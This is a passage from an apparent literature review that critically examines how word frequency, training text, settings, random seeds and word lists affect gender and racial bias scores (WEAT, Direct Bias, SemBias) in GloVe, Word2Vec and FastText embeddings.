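This bears on one of the best-known findings about the published vectors. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, scored the most frequent words in GloVe vectors from 2014 and fastText vectors from 2017, both trained on web pages. Their score is the average cosine with eight female words minus the average cosine with eight male words, divided by the standard deviation of all sixteen cosines. The table gives the share of words that lean male:

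| Most frequent words | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

Caliskan and colleagues interpret the result as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in the language of the internet. But the score uses the same sixteen gender words as the scrambling experiment, and the GloVe column shows the same decline from frequent to rare words that appeared in the scrambled text, which had no associations. They did not test for this frequency artefact.

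Word frequency alone could produce a figure as high as 77%. In the scrambled Wikipedia, frequent words leaned male with large effects, which by the usual convention means that their average score was at least 0.8 standard deviations from zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average of 0.8 standard deviations puts 79% of the words on the male side. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, and because averaging over five scrambled versions reduces the random variation between words, which makes the effect look larger. Separating the artefact from real associations would require scrambling the web text itself, which Caliskan and colleagues did not have.

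Large texts usually mention men more often than women, so they may well have a masculine default in this simpler sense. Counting pronouns shows the imbalance directly. The risk is counting it again in the vector scores and treating it as a separate fact about what common words mean.

Caliskan and colleagues suggest that fastText has a lower male share than GloVe because its 2017 text represents women better than GloVe's 2014 text. But the share is lower only among the more frequent words. Among the top 100,000, fastText has slightly more male words than GloVe, which a general improvement would not easily explain. A difference in method would explain the results at least as well. In the experiment with "he", frequency pushed common and rare words in opposite directions in GloVe and in the same direction in FastText, so one might expect a flatter decline from FastText even on identical text.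 The two texts also differ in other ways, and this release of fastText uses CBOW, so the table is not enough to choose between the explanations.

Some of the study's other conclusions also depend on which vectors are used. Among the 10,000 most frequent words associated with each gender in GloVe, 857 of the female words and 495 of the male words are adjectives. In fastText the numbers are 570 and 524. For adverbs, GloVe has 133 female and 45 male words, while fastText has 55 and 69. The evidence that more descriptive words are associated with women therefore comes mostly from GloVe.

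About 62% of 965 words related to large technology companies lean male, but so do 65% of the 10,000 most frequent words of all kinds in GloVe. Whether technology words are unusually male therefore depends on how frequent they are.

The topics of the gendered words are better evidence of stereotypes. For each gender, Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe with at least a medium lean towards it, then used a program to group them by similarity. The male groups included sport, engineering, religion and war, and the female groups included beauty, cooking, fashion and sexual slurs. Frequency can push many words towards one gender, but it doesn't obviously explain why "soldier" leans male and "recipes" leans female.

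### Rare names and the race tests

Names differ even more in frequency than pronouns do, so frequency might explain why GloVe showed strong racial bias on English Wikipedia when CBOW and FastText showed none. This suspicion comes from *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, in which van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained CBOW vectors on tweets from each of 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they calculated a WEAT score for the association of Black names with unpleasant words and compared it with surveys and other data on racial attitudes there.

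The table gives the standardised relationship between the WEAT score and each measure, first without controls, then after controlling for income, education, population and region, and finally after controlling only for how common Black names are relative to white names in the tweets. An asterisk marks a significant result:

| Measure | No controls | Social controls | Name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
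| Implicit bias in reaction-time tests | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 |
| Warmer feelings towards white people | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 |

All five relationships remained significant under the usual controls, but none did once van Loon and colleagues accounted for name frequency. Three had also run opposite to the expected direction, with less bias in tweets from places where white residents expressed more resentment.

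People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings place frequent words near other frequent words. Rare names therefore end up nearer to unpleasant words, regardless of what people write about those who have them. Where few Black Americans live, Black names are rare in the tweets, and the WEAT score rises. Van Loon and colleagues call the measured bias a complete artefact. The table doesn't fully support that claim for segregation, where the relationship is as strong after controlling for name frequency as after the social controls.

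Name frequency could plausibly explain GloVe's high scores on the full Wikipedia, but nobody has shown that it does. GloVe separates frequent from rare words most strongly, which would make it the method most vulnerable to frequency effects. The explanation would also fit the career test, where the names are common and all three methods agree. But van Loon and colleagues found the artefact in CBOW, which showed no significant racial bias on Wikipedia, and CBOW scored higher than GloVe on the smaller Wikipedia sample that Borah and colleagues used. Running the race tests on vectors trained on scrambled text would check the explanation directly, because any score above zero would have to come from frequency.

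### Possible corrections

The easiest remedy is to choose gender words with similar frequencies, as Valentini and colleagues recommend. Dropping "hers" and "him" from the standard lists would remove more than half of the gap in average log frequency in Wikipedia. They also suggest duplicating documents before training until the male and female words are equally common. However, it is hard to balance all the words at once when each list has eight, and duplicating a document also duplicates every other word in it.

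Van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for name frequency in the statistical analysis, which works when a study compares many texts but not when it examines a single embedding. They also suggest training methods that keep frequency out of the vectors. RIPA, an alternative measure from Ethayarajh and colleagues, does not divide by the lengths of the gender vectors. The frequency pattern in the vectors' directions might still affect it, and the scrambling experiments did not include it.

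The most recent proposal changes the vectors after training. Ono and colleagues apply whitening, which moves the average vector to zero and stretches or shrinks the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. If frequency accounts for the directions with the most variation, as in the vectors that Valentini and colleagues examined, whitening reduces frequency's influence on cosine similarity.

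The two static models that Ono and colleagues tested are GloVe vectors of 100 numbers trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword, and the Google News Word2Vec vectors. They did not test FastText. These are the WEAT effect sizes before and after whitening, with a dagger for results that are not significant:

| Test | GloVe before | GloVe after | Word2Vec before | Word2Vec after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names by race, longest list | 0.95 | 0.24† | 0.67 | 0.22† |
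| Names by race, shorter list | 1.32 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts, gender | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 0.09† |
| Science and arts, gender | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.59† |

The race scores fell sharply in both models, while the career scores hardly moved. This would be expected if name frequency inflates the race tests, although Ono and colleagues write that the mechanism is not clear. On mathematics, whitening widened the gap between the two models from 0.31 to 1.18, so a correction meant to make scores comparable can create a large difference between methods or remove one.

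There is clearer evidence that whitening made the bias scores more accurate for GloVe than for Word2Vec. After whitening, GloVe's correlation with human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.59 on WordSim353 and from 0.30 to 0.38 on SimLex-999. Word2Vec's fell slightly on WordSim353, from 0.69 to 0.66, and rose slightly on SimLex-999, from 0.44 to 0.47. There is therefore little independent evidence that Word2Vec's mathematics stereotype is as weak as its whitened score suggests. Whitening gives the weakest directions in the space as much influence as the strongest, and Karkada and colleagues found that the weaker patterns in Word2Vec-like models add noise to contrasts such as "man" minus "woman". That noise may have hidden a real association.

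Ono and colleagues advise researchers to report scores from before and after whitening side by side. They did not train on scrambled text, so it is unknown how much of the frequency effect whitening removes.

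## Do the published pretrained vectors differ in bias?

The published sets of pretrained vectors, which many researchers use instead of training their own, score differently on bias tests. Which set scores lowest depends on the measure and even on the word lists. A gap between two sets is weak evidence about how the methods affect bias, because each set has its own training text and settings.

### What the downloads contain

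These are the English sets that researchers compare most often, with details from the download pages of Google, Pennington and colleagues and fastText:

| Method | Training text | Tokens | Vocabulary | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | Google News | 100 billion | 3 million words and phrases | 300 |
| GloVe | Wikipedia 2014 and Gigaword | 6 billion | 400,000 | 50 to 300 |
| GloVe | Web pages (Common Crawl), smaller set | 42 billion | 1.9 million | 300 |
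| GloVe | Web pages (Common Crawl), larger set | 840 billion | 2.2 million | 300 |
| GloVe | Twitter | 27 billion | 1.2 million | 25 to 200 |
| FastText | Wikipedia 2017, news and other web text | 16 billion | 1 million | 300 |
| FastText | Web pages (Common Crawl) | 600 billion | 2 million | 300 |

Both FastText sets come in versions with and without subwords. The main comparisons of the three methods date from 2020 to 2023, so they do not include the GloVe sets that Carlson and colleagues released in 2025.

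Google News and the larger Common Crawl set for GloVe keep capital letters, while the other GloVe sets put everything in lower case. In a lower-case set, "Bill", one of the eight male names in the standard career test, shares a vector with the word for an invoice or a draft law.

The Google News vectors almost certainly come from the CBOW version of Word2Vec, though researchers disagree about this. Cultural Cartography, a site that documents pretrained vectors, quotes a forum post in which Mikolov says they are CBOW and gives the training command, which sets a maximum window of five, three noise words and a subsampling threshold of 0.00001. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) lists them as skip-gram, as does Bakarov's comparison. The confusion is understandable, because Google's download page does not name the version. The same page also offers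 vectors for people, places and other entities, trained on 100 billion words of news, with "skipgram" in the file name.

The FastText sets in the table also come from CBOW, although Rozado describes FastText as an extension of skip-gram. Mikolov and colleagues trained them with position weights, a window of 15 and ten noise words. The Google News vectors and these FastText vectors therefore come from two kinds of CBOW that differ in training text, window, number of noise words and position weights, and sometimes in subwords. Comparing them doesn't test the effect of adding subwords to skip-gram.

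Stanford and Facebook offer no vectors trained on Google's news articles, so no comparison of these downloads can separate the effect of Word2Vec from the effect of its training text. GloVe and FastText are the closest match because both have a large set of vectors trained on Common Crawl, but their texts still differ. FastText's crawl text dates from May 2017, three years after GloVe's release, and Mikolov and colleagues removed duplicate sentences from it and used a simple language model to discard low-quality pages.

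### A count of wins for FastText

In the broadest ranking of the three methods, FastText was the least biased in 8 of 12 cases. For this ranking, Sesari, Hort and Sarro (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, tested 15 published sets of vectors with WEAT, SemBias, Direct Bias and the Embedding Coherence Test. They chose the sets and measures after surveying 37 publications that had measured bias in pretrained vectors.

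If the three methods were equally likely to win each case, one of them would win at least 8 of the 12 about 6% of the time. That calculation treats the cases as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is, because the same vectors and measures recur. A count of wins also gives a tiny lead the same weight as a large one.

Sesari and colleagues also found that vectors with fewer dimensions are more biased. Among the downloads in the table, only GloVe comes in versions with fewer than 300 dimensions, so including those versions in an average would make GloVe look more biased for a reason unrelated to its training objective.

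### Three sets, four measures

Fersini and colleagues compared one set per method, all with 300 numbers per vector: Google News for Word2Vec, the larger Common Crawl set for GloVe, and the Wikipedia and news set for FastText. They do not mention whether their FastText vectors include subwords, so it is unclear whether spelling could have affected the results. The table gives the WEAT effect sizes, measured against male and female words:

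| Words compared | Word2Vec | FastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Science and arts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Intelligence and appearance | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Intelligence and sensitivity | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Positive and negative words | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Male and female roles | 1.83 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

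GloVe has the strongest stereotype on career and science, and Word2Vec has the strongest on mathematics, roles and both intelligence tests. FastText never has the strongest, but it is only 0.01 below the next-lowest set on science and 0.02 below it on intelligence and appearance.

Other measures give different rankings for the same vectors:

| Measure | Sign of more bias | Word2Vec | FastText | GloVe |
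|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, career and family | higher | 0.0059 | 0.0026 | 0.0075 |
| Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, positive and negative words | higher | 0.0204 | 0.0499 | 0.0339 |
| Embedding Coherence Test, science words | lower | 0.571 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Embedding Coherence Test, female roles | lower | 0.747 | 0.780 | 0.511 |
| SemBias, stereotyped answers | higher | 13.4% | 6.5% | 11.5% |

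GloVe is the most biased set in the first row, FastText in the second and Word2Vec in the third. In the Embedding Coherence Test, Word2Vec is the most biased on ten of the 12 word lists, and GloVe is the most biased on the two lists of roles. GloVe is the least biased on six lists and FastText on five, and the two tie on science.

Some of these leads are tiny. The scores for career, family, science and arts are consistent with lists of eight words, for which a correlation of 0.976 means that the male and female rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring words. GloVe's lead over FastText on career words, 0.976 to 0.952, amounts to one more such swap. Word2Vec's 0.571 on science reflects a much larger difference between the two rankings.

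FastText's clearest advantage is on SemBias, where it gives the stereotyped pair as its answer about half as often as Word2Vec and GloVe do. Across all 440 questions, the rates correspond to about 59 stereotyped answers for Word2Vec, 51 for GloVe and 29 for FastText. Each stereotyped pair appears in 22 questions, so a single unusual pair could account for the gap between GloVe and FastText.

Accuracy at analogies also improves a SemBias score, because the test's questions are analogies. Rozado tested the same three downloads, or close variants of them, on the Word2Vec analogies about meaning and found accuracies of 88% for FastText, 81% for GloVe and 75% for Word2Vec, the same order as on SemBias. FastText's low rate of stereotyped answers may therefore reflect a more regular representation of gender as much as weaker stereotypes.

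Fersini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the three embeddings are "consistent between them", which fairly describes the pattern of scores. In all three sets, the roles test has the highest WEAT score and the test of positive and negative words has the only negative one. Rank correlations between the sets across the seven tests are 0.86 to 0.89, or 0.6 to 0.7 without those two extreme tests. Broadly the same stereotypes are strong in all three sets, but the data don't consistently show which set is the most biased.

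### The same vectors with different word lists

Earlier researchers ran tests with the same names on two of these downloads, and their results were often very different. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested the GloVe vectors, and Ono and colleagues the Google News vectors:

| Vectors and test | Earlier result | Fersini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, career and family | 1.81 | 0.41 |
| GloVe, mathematics and arts | 1.06 | 0.38 |
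| GloVe, science and arts | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| Word2Vec, career and family | 1.89 | 0.35 |
| Word2Vec, mathematics and arts | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Word2Vec, science and arts | 1.14 | 0.90 |

Word choice probably explains most of this. The original career test uses men's and women's first names, while Fersini and colleagues represent gender with pronouns. They also appear to have made the career and family words the targets, which changes the standard deviation in the formula. The original mathematics test already has mathematics and arts words as targets, yet GloVe's score differs by 0.68. No two methods differ by that much on any test in Fersini and colleagues' WEAT results.

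In the earlier results, the downloaded Word2Vec vectors score higher than the GloVe ones on career and lower on mathematics, but the reverse is true in the later results. By contrast, when Lauscher and Glavaš trained vectors with all three methods on the same Wikipedia text and used a single set of word lists, the career scores differed by at most 0.08.

Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), researchers at Britain's financial regulator, also encountered the problem with names. *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* compared the Google News vectors, GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and Gigaword, and four other embeddings, all restricted to a shared vocabulary of 58,264 words. When the researchers represented gender with words such as "he" and "woman", none of the six embeddings showed a significant link between men and work or women and family. They attribute the difference from the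 original WEAT result to its use of names, and consider this sensitivity a flaw in the test.

Their other measures rank the two methods differently. Out of 95 analogies covering gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and social background, the researchers judged 17 of GloVe's answers biased and 19 of those from Word2Vec's Google News set. A third static set, which they describe as Word2Vec trained on selected web text, gave 24 biased answers. On this test, the two Word2Vec sets differ more from each other than the Google News set differs from GloVe.

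On Direct Bias, GloVe had larger averages and a wider spread than the Google News vectors, which Dwyer and colleagues read as more bias overall. That reading calls for caution because Ono and colleagues found that the vectors in a smaller GloVe set from the same text crowd into one part of the space, which can give almost any direction a non-zero average, even one unrelated to gender. The spread is also hard to interpret. For the Google News vectors, standard deviations ranged from 5.8 to 7.6, apparently on a scale where a cosine of 1 counts as 100. Random vectors of 300 numbers would have a standard deviation of 5.8 on that scale, so much of the measured spread would occur without any bias.

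### What changes after debiasing

Fersini and colleagues also tested two methods from Bolukbasi and colleagues for removing gender bias. Hard debiasing deletes the gender direction from neutral words and then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. Soft debiasing shrinks the gender component of neutral words while trying to preserve the products between word vectors.

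Hard debiasing brought the WEAT scores for career, mathematics and science to between −0.09 and 0.09 in all three sets of vectors, but the scores for roles were still between 0.74 and 0.82. Soft debiasing worked less evenly. It left FastText at 0.29 on science and 0.19 on mathematics, and pushed Word2Vec's mathematics score past zero to −0.20.

Hard debiasing lowers the WEAT scores partly by design. If it makes "physics" equally close to "he" and "she", a test that compares "physics" with "he" and "she" will show no difference. The SemBias results are less favourable. Hard debiasing made stereotyped answers somewhat rarer, from 13.4% to 11.6% for Word2Vec, from 6.5% to 6.1% for FastText and from 11.5% to 7.9% for GloVe. But it also made definitional answers rarer, by about 3 points for Word2Vec and GloVe and 9 for FastText. Fersini and colleagues see the lower definitional rate as a sign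 of remaining bias. But the lost answers all went to pairs unrelated to gender, so damage to the vectors explains the drop better.

More recently, *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) found a similar disagreement between bias measures. Kresin and colleagues identified the gender direction in GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText vectors, along with weaker directions of the same kind. Removing the gender direction cut Direct Bias to almost zero for all three methods, which was almost inevitable because Direct Bias measures only that direction. As they removed further directions, WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, and the pattern differed between the embeddings. Each removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions and generally changed more of the words' nearest neighbours.

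Dwyer and colleagues show that bias in individual words can survive hard debiasing. They took the 5,000 most gendered words in each embedding and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to tell from the debiased vectors whether a word had originally leaned male or female. For GloVe, it classified 92% of the remaining words correctly. Accuracy was above 77% across all six embeddings and six characteristics. A low Direct Bias or WEAT score for debiased vectors is therefore poor evidence that words with the same stereotype no longer cluster together.

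### Biases beyond gender

Rozado tested whether seven sets of pretrained vectors associate different groups with positive or negative words. The sets were the Google News vectors, the GloVe vectors trained on each of the four texts in the table, and the FastText vectors trained with subwords on both FastText texts. Rozado projected 3,623 words from a list of words labelled positive or negative onto a gender line and similar lines for other groups, then correlated the labels with the words' positions. A positive correlation on the gender line means that positive words tend to lie closer to the female end.

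Most of the sets associated positive words with women and negative words with men, although tests using common first names gave nearly neutral results in five of the seven. Most also associated names popular among African Americans with negative words. Other groups with negative associations were older people, working-class and middle-class people, people of plain appearance, Muslims and political conservatives. Results for sexual orientation varied between sets.

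Rozado repeated the tests with 16 more word lists and found similar results. One exception was the WEAT list of 50 pleasant and unpleasant words, which showed no association with gender, although most of the larger lists did. Fersini and colleagues' negative WEAT scores for positive and negative words suggest that positive words lean female in all three of their sets, which agrees with Rozado's main finding.

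Word frequency probably doesn't explain the gender result. Positive words tend to be more common than negative ones, and common words tend to lean male in GloVe and Word2Vec, so frequency should push positive words towards men. Frequency could, however, exaggerate the result for African-American names, as it did in the tweets that van Loon and colleagues studied.

Rozado concludes that concern about bias against women in word embeddings is "perhaps overstated", but the evidence shows only that the average tone of words near women is not negative. A stereotype can be pleasant in tone and still associate women with beauty and men with authority. Dwyer and colleagues describe such a pattern in Caliskan and colleagues' work on GloVe, where words that lean female tend to be more pleasant and words that lean male tend to suggest more activity and control. Rozado's criticism of selective occupation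 lists is fair, since "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer" lean male in most of the sets, as do "programmer" and "engineer".

Across all these tests, the average correlation between the seven sets was 0.77, which suggests that neither the method nor the text completely changes which groups have positive or negative associations. Dev and Phillips also saw similar gender patterns in the Google News vectors and in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, web pages and Twitter. But correlation doesn't measure how strong the associations are, so the methods could still encode different amounts of bias.

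GloVe trained on Twitter is the only set in Rozado's study with no apparent overall tendency to associate positive words with one gender more than the other. The other three GloVe sets associate positive words with women, so GloVe's training objective alone cannot explain the neutral result. The tweets may explain it, but this set also has shorter vectors than the others and the lowest accuracy on tests of similarity and analogy. The study includes only one Word2Vec set, trained on Google News, so an unusual result from it cannot be checked against other Word2Vec sets and could be mistaken for a property of the method.

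## How much do the text, the settings and chance matter compared with the method?

To judge whether a gap of 0.2 between two WEAT scores comes from the methods, researchers need to know how much the score varies when the method stays the same. They have measured this by removing articles from a training text, changing the settings, retraining with only the random numbers changed, and swapping the words in the test. Several of these changes move gender scores as much as switching between Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText does.

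### Tracing a score to individual articles

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues asked how much each document in a training text contributes to a WEAT score. They could not measure this directly by deleting one document at a time, retraining and comparing the scores, because their New York Times collection had too many articles (1.4 million) and random differences between training runs would hide the effect of a single article.

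They therefore estimated the effect from GloVe embeddings they had already trained. GloVe's table of co-occurrence counts is the sum of the counts from all the documents, so removing an article means subtracting its counts. If the context vectors and offset terms stay fixed, each word's vector depends only on that word's row of the table, and its new position is approximately

ṽ = v − H⁻¹ (g̃ − g)

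Here v is the word's original vector. The gradient g is the slope of the word's total weighted error at v, and g̃ is the same slope without the article's counts. The matrix H measures how sharply the slope changes as the vector moves. H is large for a common word because it has many co-occurrences, so removing the article barely moves its vector, while a rare word's vector moves further. Only the words in the WEAT lists need new vectors, so it is practical to check every article.

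To test the estimates, Brunet and colleagues removed sets of the most influential articles and trained five new embeddings on each reduced text. The predicted and actual scores agreed almost perfectly, with an r² of at least 0.985. The effect size for science and arts was 1.14 on the full collection and became negative when they removed the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the stereotype, 0.07% of the total.

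The effect also appeared in Word2Vec, but was weaker. Brunet and colleagues trained Word2Vec's CBOW model on the same texts as GloVe, with the same vocabulary, vector length and window. Removing the 10,000 articles that mattered most for GloVe, 0.7% of the total, cut CBOW's score from 1.35 to 0.11 without significantly changing its accuracy on analogies. The two methods therefore seem to learn this stereotype from much the same articles. Their scores also agreed well on 2,000 WEAT tests with randomly generated word lists (r² = 0.80).

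These removals are worst cases, because a program searched for the articles that would move the score most. Removing 10,000 New York Times articles at random never changed a score significantly in six trials.

The effects of many influential articles make intuitive sense. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened the stereotype, and an obituary of a male astronomer strengthened it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, so they must have acted through second-order association. A large share of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists, and removing articles changed the vectors of rare words most. A score based on lists of eight words can therefore depend heavily on one or two of them.

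Swapping the explicit gender words in a text has a more limited effect. Dev and Phillips took the text of Wikipedia and swapped each word from 75 gendered pairs for its partner with a 50% chance, so that "he was a doctor" might become "she was a doctor". GloVe vectors trained on the result still had a gender direction, though a somewhat weaker one. They now completed "man is to woman as doctor is to" with "dr" instead of "nurse", but still completed "he is to she as strong is to" with "weak". Dev and Phillips conclude that subtler signs of gender remain in the text after the swaps.

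### News, tweets and medical research

Differences between whole fields of writing can be larger. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, ran five WEAT tests on published Word2Vec vectors from news, tweets and PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They represented gender with words such as "he" and "mother". An asterisk marks a significant result:

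| Words compared | Google News | Twitter | PubMed, window of 2 | PubMed, window of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.37* | 1.31* | −0.42 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.02* | 0.65 | −1.40 | −1.20 |
| Science and arts | 1.25* | 0.74 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| Intelligence and appearance | 0.98* | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Strength and weakness | 0.89* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.72* |

Chaloner and Maldonado conclude that PubMed has the least gender bias, but their significance test can detect only the expected stereotype. PubMed's effect size of −1.40 is large and in the opposite direction, with mathematics words leaning female relative to arts words. Its p-value of 0.9996 means that almost every random split of the words gave a higher result.

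The reversal may come mostly from how research papers use words and have little to do with attitudes in medicine. In a research paper "novel" usually means "new", and "art" often belongs to "state of the art", so the arts list probably doesn't measure the arts there. The same word list can measure different things in different texts, which makes the gap between PubMed and news hard to interpret.

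The sets also differ in their settings, and the Google News vectors were probably trained with CBOW, while the others were trained with skip-gram. Lauscher and Glavaš provide better evidence that the text alone can matter a lot. They compared GloVe vectors trained on web pages, Wikipedia and tweets, and found a gap of 0.7 on career and family.

### Longer vectors, lower scores?

Direct Bias, the average absolute cosine between neutral words and the gender direction, falls as vectors gain dimensions. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues, 2019) reports this for skip-gram vectors trained on one sample of Wikipedia and for published GloVe vectors. The score varied more with the number of dimensions than with the choice of text, and in some cases changing the number of dimensions changed which text looked more biased.

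They suspect that geometry explains the fall, because arbitrary pairs of words also become less similar in longer vectors. Two random directions in n dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/πn), which is 0.16 for 25 dimensions, 0.08 for 100 and 0.05 for 300. A 25-dimensional embedding could therefore have twice the Direct Bias of a 100-dimensional one without any difference in stereotypes. The same effect may contribute to Sesari and colleagues' finding that shorter vectors are more biased. The order of occupations from most female to most male depends less on vector length, and changed little between vectors of 128 dimensions or more.

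A uniform shrinking of cosines leaves the WEAT effect size unchanged, but the score still varies with vector length. Rai and Awekar (2023), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained CBOW and FastText on English Wikipedia with seven vector lengths from 20 to 1,000. These are the averages over the seven lengths, with the standard deviations in brackets:

| Test | CBOW | FastText |
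|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.85 (0.04) | −0.49 (0.30) |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.40 (0.49) | −0.19 (0.18) |
| Science and arts | 1.26 (0.36) | −0.18 (0.27) |
| Flowers and insects | 1.12 (0.55) | 0.65 (0.12) |

CBOW's three gender scores tended to fall as the vectors got longer, but with seven lengths tested, only the correlation for career and family (−0.84) was statistically significant. FastText's scores had no common trend.

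Rai and Awekar's FastText column is probably unreliable, so the huge difference it shows between methods may not be real. On career and family, Lauscher and Glavaš obtained 1.83 from FastText vectors trained on Wikipedia, and Borah and colleagues obtained 1.89. Rai and Awekar's score for flowers and insects is also low, where Lauscher and Glavaš found 1.67, which suggests a general problem with Rai and Awekar's vectors. They do not explain the result, and they describe WEAT as running from −1 to 1 but report scores outside that range.

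### What a wider window changes

A narrow window mostly records grammar. In "The nurse finished the night shift, and then she drove home", a window of two words on each side pairs "nurse" with "the" and "finished", which could appear around almost any word for a person. Training therefore places "nurse" near words that could replace it in a sentence, such as "teacher". A window of 30 also includes "night", "shift" and "home", so training places "nurse" closer to words on the same topic, such as "hospital".

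The window size could change a gender score in two ways. "She" comes seven words after "nurse", so Word2Vec would not normally pair them with a maximum window of 2, but would do so 80% of the time with a maximum of 30. A wide window also gives "he" and "she" more distinct contexts, because their immediate neighbours are largely the same verbs while the passages around them differ in topic. In languages with grammatical gender, a narrow window might instead raise the scores, since the articles and adjectives that agree with a noun usually stand next to it.

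The PubMed vectors fit the prediction for English. All five scores were higher with the wider window, and the score for career and family rose from −0.42 to 0.67. Neither of those two values is significant, though, and with only one embedding per window, it is unclear how much of the change was due to chance. Chaloner and Maldonado leave the cause to later research.

In the standard software, the default window size is 15 for GloVe and 5 for Word2Vec. Researchers who keep both defaults may therefore mistake the effect of a wider window for an effect of GloVe.

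### Minimum counts and training passes

The minimum word count and the size of the text both affect which words get a vector. Chaloner and Maldonado trained FastText on GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns, and the resulting vocabulary had only 7,400 words. It lacked 21 of the 25 intelligence words and 18 of the 25 appearance words, so the score of −0.64 compares four intelligence words with seven appearance words.

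No study covered so far isolates the effect of the minimum count on a bias score. As a precaution, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* compared minimum counts of 20 and 100, and vectors of 100 and 300 numbers, and chose the most suitable combination before measuring any bias.

The number of passes through the text is hard to match across methods. With a maximum window of 5, the average window covers three words on each side, so skip-gram makes about six predictions for every one by CBOW. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* used whole documents as the window, which raised the ratio to about 500. It therefore gave skip-gram 5 passes and CBOW 200, but skip-gram still made 12 times as many updates. GloVe's passes over its table of counts aren't comparable with either.

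Extra passes over the text can also change what a bias score measures, since Valentini and colleagues found that word frequency becomes more prominent in skip-gram vectors as training continues.

### Differences between identical runs

Training starts from random numbers determined by a seed, so two runs with the same text and settings but different seeds produce different vectors. Brunet and colleagues trained GloVe with ten seeds on each text. The standard deviation of the science and arts score was 0.12 for the New York Times and 0.15 for the much smaller Simple English Wikipedia. With a standard deviation of 0.12, the scores from two runs would differ by up to about 0.34 in 95% of cases.

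Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested how much the random seed affects the bias scores of individual words. They trained SGNS and GloVe with 32 seeds each on three texts: Wikipedia articles and two Reddit forums, one about science and one about history. They scored each word against 23 gendered pairs, such as "father–mother", and measured how consistent the pattern of scores was across seeds. A value of 1 means perfect consistency, and values below 0.5 count as poor.

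Most words had reliability scores above 0.6. Common words were more reliable than rare ones. For SGNS on Wikipedia, 0.01% of 10,000 common words scored below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Singular pairs such as "boy–girl" were more reliable than plural ones. Shortening the SGNS vectors from 300 numbers to 100, or cutting the training passes from five to three, did not change the overall pattern.

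The choice between SGNS and GloVe accounted for 18% of the variation in reliability across seeds, and the choice of text for 1%. These figures concern how repeatable a word's score is, not how biased the word is, so they don't show how much either choice affects bias. Du and colleagues also kept each program's default settings, including the different windows, and note that their results therefore don't show which algorithm is more reliable.

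Later findings on consistency across random seeds are mixed. The review *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) contrasts the high consistency found in static embeddings with the low consistency across seeds found in another 2021 study. It points out that inconsistent scores need not mean a faulty measure, because the seed may change which biases a model learns. Scores can vary substantially in contextual models. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports a correlation of only about 0.60 between professions' bias scores from training runs with different seeds.

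Changing the random seed does not change the training text. To include chance variation in the text as well, *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) trained 20 skip-gram embeddings per text, each on a random resample of its documents. The "seeds" in the title are the words used in bias tests, which are another source of variation.

### The words in the test

In a single embedding, changing the gendered words used to measure bias can reverse the result for an occupation. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions in the Google News vectors against ten pairs such as "she–he" and "woman–man". With either cosine similarity or RIPA, only about a quarter of the professions leaned toward the same gender for every pair. In about two-thirds of cases, switching pairs moved a profession's score by more than one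 standard deviation of the scores for common words. With RIPA, for example, "surgeon" leans male for "she–he" but female for "woman–man". Making the profession plural can also reverse the result. With cosine similarity, "surgeon" leans male and "surgeons" leans female.

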